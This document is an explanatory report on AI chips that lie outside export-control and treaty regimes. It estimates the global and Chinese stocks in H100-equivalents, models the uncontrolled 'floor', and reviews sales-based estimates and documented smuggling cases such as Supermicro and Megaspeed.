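# AI chips already outside control and the limits they set on nonproliferation

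## What it means for AI chips to be outside control, and why they set a floor

AI chips are processors built to train and run large artificial intelligence models. Developers of the most capable models use tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Governments therefore treat the chips as a way to influence who develops AI and on what scale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have drafted treaties under which states would monitor every large collection of the chips.

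These measures have to contend with the chips that already exist. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. If a control regime (a set of rules and the governments that enforce them) covers only chips made from now on, the older chips stay where they are, including some whose owners those governments cannot find or cannot compel to declare what they hold. The computing power of these undeclared chips sets a floor, which is the least uncontrolled computing power that the regime's members must accept, however well they police new production.

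### AI chips, graphics cards and the H100-equivalent

Training a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's AI chips descend from the graphics processors that draw images in video games, and the two kinds of chip are still similar. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022 at about $34,000, performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of very fast memory. The company's RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 210 trillion and has 32 gigabytes, according to Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026). The H100 also has high-speed links to neighboring chips, so many of them can work together on a model too large for one.

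A gaming card is slower and harder to combine with others, but it is still useful for AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that the best gaming cards are arguably more cost-effective for AI than data center chips, and that large companies avoid them for legal and practical reasons. Any legal definition of an AI chip therefore has to set a cutoff within a continuous range of products. The US export rule of October 2023 bases its cutoff on total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. As Rhodium Group's *All In* explains, exporters need a license to send China a chip that scores 4,800 or more, or one that scores at least 1,600 and has a high enough score relative to its area. The H100 scores 15,840.

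To add up chips of different speeds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Some treaty designers use 16-bit operations instead, but this seldom changes the result much because chips are usually twice as fast at 8-bit operations as at 16-bit ones.

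The unit describes how fast a chip can calculate under ideal conditions. Real performance also depends on how quickly data moves between memory and processor, how quickly chips exchange data with each other, and how well the software suits the hardware. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns users not to expect a model trained on one type of chip to run well on another without adaptation. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market to stay within the 2023 rule, so the chip must score below 4,800, less than a third of an H100's score. Yet the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model), according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Counting H20s in H100e therefore understates their capacity to run models. The same measure may overstate other stocks, such as Huawei's. Huawei now supplies more of China's computing power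 than Nvidia by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that rated speed may not match real performance.

H100e is becoming a less accurate measure of the real work chips can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to raw speed. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. For running agents, older chips are therefore falling behind new ones faster than their H100e figures suggest.

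A total in H100e also doesn't show how the chips are arranged. Ten thousand gaming cards spread across ten thousand homes are, for now, much worse for training a large model than ten thousand chips in one building, which can train one together.

### Why controls act on new chips

The installed base, or stock, is all the AI chips that manufacturers have delivered and that still work. The flow is the chips they make and deliver in a given period. Export controls act on the flow, because they require an exporter to get a license before shipping. Production controls also act on the flow, at the factory.

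New chips are much easier to track than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data center. They know of no central tracking for the millions of chips that already exist, only public estimates that are often very uncertain.

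A government can tighten control over new chip sales while leaving chips already sold in place, as a recent US decision shows. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, announced that it would not enforce a new worldwide licensing rule. That left exporters unsure whether they still needed a license to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries such as Malaysia. A year later BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they did. In the meantime, hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone to these subsidiaries, according to a single industry source quoted by Reuters and cited in investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026). The guidance does not recall those chips, and until further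 notice it lets bona fide data center operators who otherwise comply with the export rules keep using, storing and servicing them.

Conditions attached to a sale could continue to apply to a chip after delivery, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the conditions on licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China are difficult to audit and enforce.

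### Who belongs to the regime

Whether a chip is outside control depends on which governments take part in the control regime. Chinese companies lawfully own large numbers of chips, including the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits, and Huawei's Ascend series, which China produces itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists these as ordinary Chinese holdings. For a US-led regime without China, they are the clearest example of an uncontrolled stock, because US officials can neither order Chinese companies to declare the chips nor inspect the buildings that hold them.

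The same chips would be inside the regime if China joined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led jointly by the United States and China. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every covered chip cluster on its territory. A cluster is covered if its chips total more than 16 H100e and share a site, are connected by fast links or work together on a task. Export controls would then apply mainly to states that stayed out.

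Joining an agreement does not by itself make a country's chips visible. The obstacle becomes a lack of trust instead of a lack of jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to suspect the other of hiding chips, and Aarne and Petrie note that a government could press companies to falsify their records. Still, a government that signs gives others a right to ask and to inspect, which nobody has over a non-member.

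Chips can escape a regime in five ways, and a change of membership affects each differently.

Lawful holdings in non-member states depend the most on which states are members, as the Chinese case shows. They are also the best documented, because sellers report their revenue and analysts can estimate deliveries.

Smuggled chips lack that documentation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a wide margin of error. Chinese law does not forbid dealers to sell such chips, so if China joined an agreement, it could order their current owners to declare them. Inspectors would have trouble checking these declarations because the manufacturer's records typically end with a front company in another country.

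Member states would also contain small undeclared holdings. Some would be legal, because the MIRI draft exempts sets of up to 16 H100e (about $500,000 in 2025) from monitoring, provided owners do not combine them to evade the limit. Others would belong to owners who fail to declare clusters above that limit. An agreement with more members has more such holdings to find, although each government has police and tax records to help find them.

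Consumer hardware would stay outside control almost regardless of who joined an agreement. Aarne and Petrie think it would be impractical to recall the gaming cards already in people's homes, and they would probably exempt such cards altogether, provided nobody could stockpile them. Nobody knows precisely how much computing power this exemption would leave outside control. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on training one model across many sites, notes that policymakers still need an estimate of how much consumer cards and small clusters could jointly supply.

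Renting chips abroad over the internet creates a different kind of gap. The chips may be in a well-documented data center in a member state while the person using them is in a country that could not lawfully import them. US rules generally permit this, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists, and the Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. Chinese companies have also had foreign subsidiaries buy chips and then used them remotely, as Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) describes. If the host state is a member, its government knows or can find out where the chips are, so they are not strictly part of the uncontrolled stock. Their use is uncontrolled, but members can regain control of it by changing the rules for data center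 operators. If the host state is not a member, the chips count among its lawful holdings, whoever rents them.

### A model of the floor and three ways to read it

A short formula connects these groups to the passage of time. Let S₀ be the uncontrolled stock, in H100e, on the day a regime takes effect. Let s(t) be the fraction of it that still works t years later, and L(t) the working chips that have escaped control since that day, whether through smuggling, secret production or owners who stop reporting. Uncontrolled computing power is then

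U(t) = S₀ · s(t) + L(t).

The floor is the uncontrolled stock that remains if members control every new chip, so that L(t) is zero: F(t) = S₀ · s(t). S₀ depends on membership and the rules on small holdings, and s(t) depends on wear and breakdown. Members can later lower the floor by finding, registering or buying back old chips, which removes those chips from the uncontrolled stock.

The absolute reading is F(t) itself, measured in H100e, which can only fall if there is no leakage. The relative reading is F(t) divided by the world's total computing power at the time, which gives the share outside control. The effective reading is F(t) multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since the regime began. If developers can reach a given level of ability with a quarter of the operations they once needed, each old chip counts as four.

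An example with invented round numbers shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose that 100 of the world's 1,000 units are uncontrolled at the start. Three years later, a fifth of the uncontrolled chips have failed, the world total has quadrupled, and algorithms need a quarter of the operations they did at the start.

| Reading | At the start | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (H100e) | 100 | 80 |
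| Relative (share of world total) | 10% | 2% |
| Effective (in starting-year terms) | 100 | 320 |

The effective floor rises in any year when algorithms improve faster than chips fail. If nine chips in ten survive the year, algorithms need to improve by just over 11% for the floor to rise.

The terms of an agreement can change this pattern. A treaty that stopped chip production would stop the world total from growing. If controlled and uncontrolled chips then wore out at the same rate, the relative floor would not fall. A treaty that halted research on better algorithms, as the MIRI draft tries to do, would keep the effective floor close to the absolute one.

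Writers on chip control disagree about which reading matters. Aarne and Petrie lean toward the relative one. They argue that better algorithms help those with many chips as well as those with few, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use that lead to build defenses. On this view, governing the most advanced systems of the day is enough, even as old hardware becomes more capable. Scher and colleagues reject the idea that new chips will make the old ones unimportant, and write that risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips". But their reasoning rests on the effective reading. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored would shrink at the same pace, until ordinary home computers became a concern.

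The right measure depends on the harm. If the worry is that a rival state will overtake the leading developers, the natural measure is its share of the world's computing power, and the regime's position improves over time. If the worry is that someone will use AI to design a biological weapon, the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, and more computing power elsewhere helps only if its owners can use it to build a defense in time. Aarne and Petrie concede that even small amounts of uncontrolled computing power might be dangerous. If so, they write, the world would have to rely on intelligence agencies and the police, because limits on new consumer chips would do little about the cards already sold.

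## Sales records: how many AI chips exist and who holds them

Estimating how many AI chips are outside control requires an estimate of how many exist in total, but most chip companies do not publish how many they sell. Epoch AI's sales database therefore estimates unit sales from the companies' reported revenue. Many public figures on the installed base, including those for China, rely at least partly on this database.

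### From revenue to chips

To estimate how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold, Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter from AI processors and servers, which excludes gaming cards and networking equipment. It splits that revenue among chip models, based mainly on what executives say on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100e.

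The number of chips sold can be estimated from revenue, as with Nvidia's H20. Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from AI processors and servers in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI attributes about 13% of that, or roughly $13.3 billion, to the H20. At about $12,200 each, that makes 1.1 million chips, close to the estimate of about a million shipped in 2024 by analysts cited by Reuters. Each H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100-equivalents (H100e), so the total is about 160,000 H100e.

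Prices are the least certain input, because large buyers negotiate their own prices. Epoch AI uses a price range for each chip model and year, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. For most designs, it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges. It reports the median result and the interval that contains 90% of the results.

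Other designers disclose less, so Epoch AI estimates their sales indirectly. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. From Broadcom's reported total AI chip revenue, Epoch AI infers that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. It estimates the price of each chip by adding Broadcom's likely profit margin to the cost of the parts, which gives about $12,000 for the newest TPU in the data. A semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000 for the same chip, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

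### Checks against the companies' own counts

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that through October of that year the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million of their successor, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model gives estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two totals, 7 million and 6.84 million, differ by about 2%.

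The split between generations is less accurate, with the Blackwell count about 15% too low. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to the older chips or set the Blackwell price too high. The error affects the estimate of computing power more than the chip count, since a Blackwell B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If the 460,000 missing chips were all B200s, they would add more than a million H100e. The shortfall in computing power would be smaller if Nvidia had sold more of the cheaper, slower Blackwell models than Epoch AI assumes.

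In early January 2026, before Amazon had disclosed a total, Epoch AI used data center evidence and analysts' reports to estimate that the company had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. In February, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure and reports that its own estimate was too high. Estimates for companies that have not confirmed a count, such as Huawei, could plausibly be off by a similar margin.

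The database also leaves out AI chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and various startups, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It omits gaming cards too. These are a much smaller business for Nvidia, whose data center products have brought in close to 90% of its revenue in recent years, but the cards' share of computing power may be larger than their share of revenue because they offer a lot of speed for their price. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. It counts a chip when Nvidia delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers, so the chip may not run in a data center until months later.

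### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e. The methodology now gives about 20 million, more than half of it sold in 2025. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 probably account for most of the increase. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of that quarter's sales, puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the five designers it includes. This implies a total of about 4.5 million.

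Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips and periods run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The world total should have a smaller percentage error, because some errors cancel and the best-documented company supplies most of the chips. However, an error common to every Nvidia price would not cancel.

The stock has grown a lot since the end of 2025. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in the first nine months of 2026 would add about 22 million H100e, bringing the total to a little over 40 million. The latest figures for Google's chips fit this extrapolation. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about twice what the Voronoi chart shows for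 Google three quarters earlier. Most breakdowns by owner and country stop at the end of 2025, so they describe the earlier stock of 20 million H100e.

### Owners and countries

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had around 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, and Epoch AI attributes almost 4 million of those to Google's TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total.

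These figures show who owns the chips, which is often not who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies, so Epoch AI counts those chips under the cloud companies. A regulator trying to find the chips would go to Microsoft or Amazon first.

Everyone else held a little under a quarter of the stock, or more than 4 million H100e. This remainder includes the developer xAI and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, which are easy to find, along with many owners that Epoch AI does not identify and groups as "Other". The estimated size of that group is sensitive to counting errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", and removed about a million H100e. This correction was 5% of the world total and nearly as large as the entire stock that Chinese companies were then thought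 to own.

American companies also build data centers abroad, so ownership does not show where chips are located. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, or around 3.6 million H100e if the same share applies to the stock at the end of 2025.

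### China's holdings by type of chip

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips that Chinese buyers acquired legally, model by model. It takes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei numbers largely from Epoch AI and adds chips from nine smaller Chinese designers.

| Chips bought or made legally in China | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (sold before the October 2022 controls) | 198,000 | 62,000 |
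| Nvidia A800 (export version of the A100) | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 (export version of the H100) | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Nine other Chinese designers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |
| Total | 4,411,000 | 1,367,000 |

The average chip in the table has less than a third of the rated speed of an H100, so inspectors would have to account for more than three chips to cover one H100e. The H20 is the most common chip but contributes only a sixth of the computing power. It matters far more for running trained AI models, where, by the Institute for Progress's comparison, China's H20s can do the work of about 1.8 million H100s.

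Huawei supplies about half of the computing power in the table, and its numbers are among the least certain. Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 650,000 of the newer 910C chips, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. Epoch AI trusts SemiAnalysis most because its work is more detailed, and estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds for that year, which would be about 150,000 H100e even if all of them were 910Cs. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, since Huawei relied on processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on imported memory until the United States tightened its controls.

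If that explanation holds, both figures could be right. The higher one would describe the chips Huawei has already delivered, and the lower one would better indicate how many China could make in 2025 if imports of parts stopped.

Cambricon is the best documented of the smaller designers. Its annual report gives sales of 117,436 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that about 110,000 of them were its main AI chip, each equivalent to about a quarter of an H100. The company's reported target for 2026 is 500,000 chips.

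### Why ChinaTalk's total is more than twice Epoch AI's

ChinaTalk estimates the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's first ownership estimate was far lower. A New York Times article, excerpted in the chip newsletter issue *Weekly*, puts Chinese companies' total at 1.16 million at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. The 2025 figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of their share, just over 5%.

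Nearly all of the gap comes from three kinds of computing power that Epoch AI had left out:

- chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet (about 1,026,000 H100e)
- smuggled chips (452,000)
- chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei (204,000)

Without these, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.16 million. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's numbers for most of that remainder, so it is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI has since added smuggled chips to its ownership data, using a higher estimate than ChinaTalk's.

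There are two outside checks on the total. A companion ChinaTalk article by Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. ChinaTalk describes the two calculations as independent, but is confident in the result only to within an order of magnitude. The other check comes from a reader, who pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If those are 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips physically in China, including smuggled ones.

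The 1.8 million figure is more useful for a US-led regime without China because it excludes chips in countries that may be members. It is about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025, close to the 10% that Epoch AI derives from customs and production data.

### H200 deliveries in 2026

In January 2026, the United States began to consider applications to export the H200 to China, subject to security conditions. The H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 and more memory. These exports could have expanded China's legal stock quickly, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

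By then much of the delay was on the Chinese side. Beijing wants to limit the country's reliance on American technology and requires its own import approval. It began granting approvals case by case in August, and the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips. Each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that they were to remain in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

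In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), which also draws on Reuters, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on October 25 (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

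The sales figure and the Hong Kong figure are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI puts 2025 prices for Hopper chips at $22,000 to $30,000, so revenue of $2.4 billion corresponds to 80,000 to 110,000 H200s. At those prices, a stockpile of 600,000 would have cost at least $13 billion, and sales in earlier quarters cannot make up the difference if deliveries were negligible until July. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales under server makers in other countries, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile.

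Deliveries to the mainland were therefore probably in the tens of thousands, which adds little to the 1.8 million H100e already there. But if the Hong Kong figure is right, Beijing's approval could more than double China's stock of legally imported chips without further shipments from Nvidia.

### Southeast Asia and the Gulf

The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are the most uncertain part of ChinaTalk's total, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. Southeast Asia accounts for the largest share. The biggest item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, and Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in the region. ChinaTalk based its estimate on tender documents and press reports, then multiplied it to allow for unreported deals. It asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

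Data center construction also gives a rough sense of how many chips a country might hold. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel says that Malaysia has been adding around three gigawatts of capacity over a few years. Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 700,000 H100e and draws 1.1 gigawatts. If filled with similar chips, Malaysia's new capacity could hold about 1.9 million H100e. The true figure is probably well below that, because some of the capacity serves ordinary computing and planned capacity can take years to fill.

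Patel also names the Middle East as a place where Chinese customers could get access to chips. Holdings in the Gulf are harder to quantify than those in Malaysia. Epoch AI's ownership data have no category for the region, so a Gulf company's chips would normally fall under "Other", and chips that an American cloud company installs in the Gulf count as American.

### Large sites and chips without a known location

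Much of the stock is in a small number of very large sites. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months. Amazon's Trainium2 chips are an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that about a million of them were operating at two campuses, New Carlisle and one in Mississippi, at the end of 2025. Amazon reported a total of 1.4 million a few weeks later, so two inspection teams could have covered about 70% of the worldwide stock of Trainium2 chips.

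China's largest sites are smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Much less is known about how the rest of the stock is divided between large and small sites, because public datasets locate only a fraction of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, compiled a list of clusters from public sources and estimated that it covered 10–20% of the world total. Epoch AI's cluster data still covered 10–20% in 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*. A separate Epoch AI project, which finds large data centers through satellite images and permits, also covers a minority of the stock.

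A nonproliferation regime could still control most of the chips missing from these datasets. Amazon, Google and the other large owners know where their chips are, and a government with authority over them could require a list. Since five companies own 71% of the computing power, a few such orders would locate far more of it than all the public research has.

The several million H100e that belong to smaller or unidentified owners are harder to locate, as are the chips in China. Public information about Chinese sites is especially sparse. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data to compare countries, and it treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. Sales records can show that China has more than a million H100e, but not which buildings contain them.

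## Court cases and market reports: how many chips were smuggled to China

Nvidia's revenue includes smuggled chips, but the records list their buyers as outside China. Researchers therefore use indictments, journalists' interviews with dealers, and online advertisements to estimate how many ended up in China.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world total at that time, or roughly what the American developer xAI had. If ChinaTalk is right that China's lawful stock was 1.37 million H100e, smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power in China at the median estimate, and more than half at the top of the interval.

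Epoch AI estimates how many chips were smuggled to China in two ways. One counts chips when they leave a lawful supply chain outside China (diversion), and the other counts them when they reach a user inside China, usually through a dealer (resale). The two counts should be about the same because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

### Known diversion cases

For the first count, Epoch AI compiled public allegations from 2024 and 2025. It left out attempts known to have failed, which can involve large sums. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one case in which US authorities accuse three men of ordering 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance checks stopped the purchase.

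The remaining 12 cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them, named after the companies Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power. The other ten range from six chips sold by a college student to about 10,000 linked to the company Aperia.

### Supermicro

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a California company that builds servers containing Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and that brokers moved most of them on to China.

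Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming that half were Nvidia's B200s. The indictment gives a figure for arrivals only for April and May 2025, when servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China. At the same average price, those servers would equal about 29,000 H100e. For the rest, Epoch AI relies on the prosecutors' claim that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers itself. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

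The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

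Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not show how many servers reached China. Prosecutors also say Sun helped set up dummy servers for a US inspector to see in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. If so, even an in-person inspection can produce a false count.

### Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had cataloged servers containing about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 chips as equivalent to 111,000 H100s, because it assumes that most were B200s. The gap alone does not show that the chips went to China, so Epoch AI's model uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that arrived there.

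Nvidia disputes that any of Megaspeed's chips are missing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that the company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). On December 1 he told Congress in writing that "to the best of my knowledge" Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). If he is right, Epoch AI's total for known cases falls by about 40%.

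US officials are less sure. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges.

Six days later, Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six other entities to its Entity List, so that they need a license to buy advanced American technology. The department cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). A listing based on risk does not establish that any chips reached China. Megaspeed says its business was lawful (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed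 linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026) and has promised to cooperate with US authorities (Scripps News, *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation*, 2026).

Within days, Bloomberg reported bank documents showing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the equipment included a GB300 NVL72 rack. A full rack has 72 chips, equal to about 180 H100e if each chip matches a B200's speed, which is a tiny part of the alleged gap. How the chips got to China remains unclear, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia chips found in Chinese datacenter linked to Alice Huang* (2026).

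Reuters then reported, from internal company documents, that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, almost three times the $4.6 billion of imports on which Epoch AI based its estimate. Selling the hardware to Megaspeed would not have been illegal, according to International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026). Contracts can include orders that were never delivered, but if Megaspeed received much more than $4.6 billion worth, Epoch AI's upper limit of 50,000 diverted chips could be too low.

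Nvidia's broader position has changed since 2025. That year, Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion (quoted in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*). By May 2026, a spokesperson had told Gerut that Nvidia's own checks had led to prosecutions and that it gives no service or support to diverted systems.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI first reduces the total from known cases to allow for false or exaggerated reports, keeping a median of about 80%. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that investigators and journalists have found. Its median estimate of that rate is about 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%.

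A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on that rate. With the middle of Epoch AI's range for Supermicro and Megaspeed, the known cases come to about 190,000 H100e, or 150,000 after the 20% reduction. Detection rates then give these totals:

- about 190,000 H100e at 80% detection
- about 600,000 at 25%
- about 1.5 million at 10%

Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about detection alone could therefore produce nearly the whole range. An endnote to the estimate gives the highest detection rate as 60% instead of 80%, which would raise the simplified version's lowest total to 250,000.

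The 25% median draws on studies of other offenses, which estimate that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects chip diversion to be easier to detect than most smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. It also thinks the known large schemes may make up most of the total.

The rate may be lower, partly because BIS, the US export control agency, has had few resources for enforcement. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. CNAS also notes that this budget had shrunk in real terms. Investigations often take years, as a lawyer told Gerut, so some chips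 diverted in 2025 may not appear in a public case until much later.

### The resale market in China

The second count starts with dealers inside China. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China in about three months, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. Epoch AI converts that to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

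CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Where sellers reported their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and individual card listings about 400. Together, the listings implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

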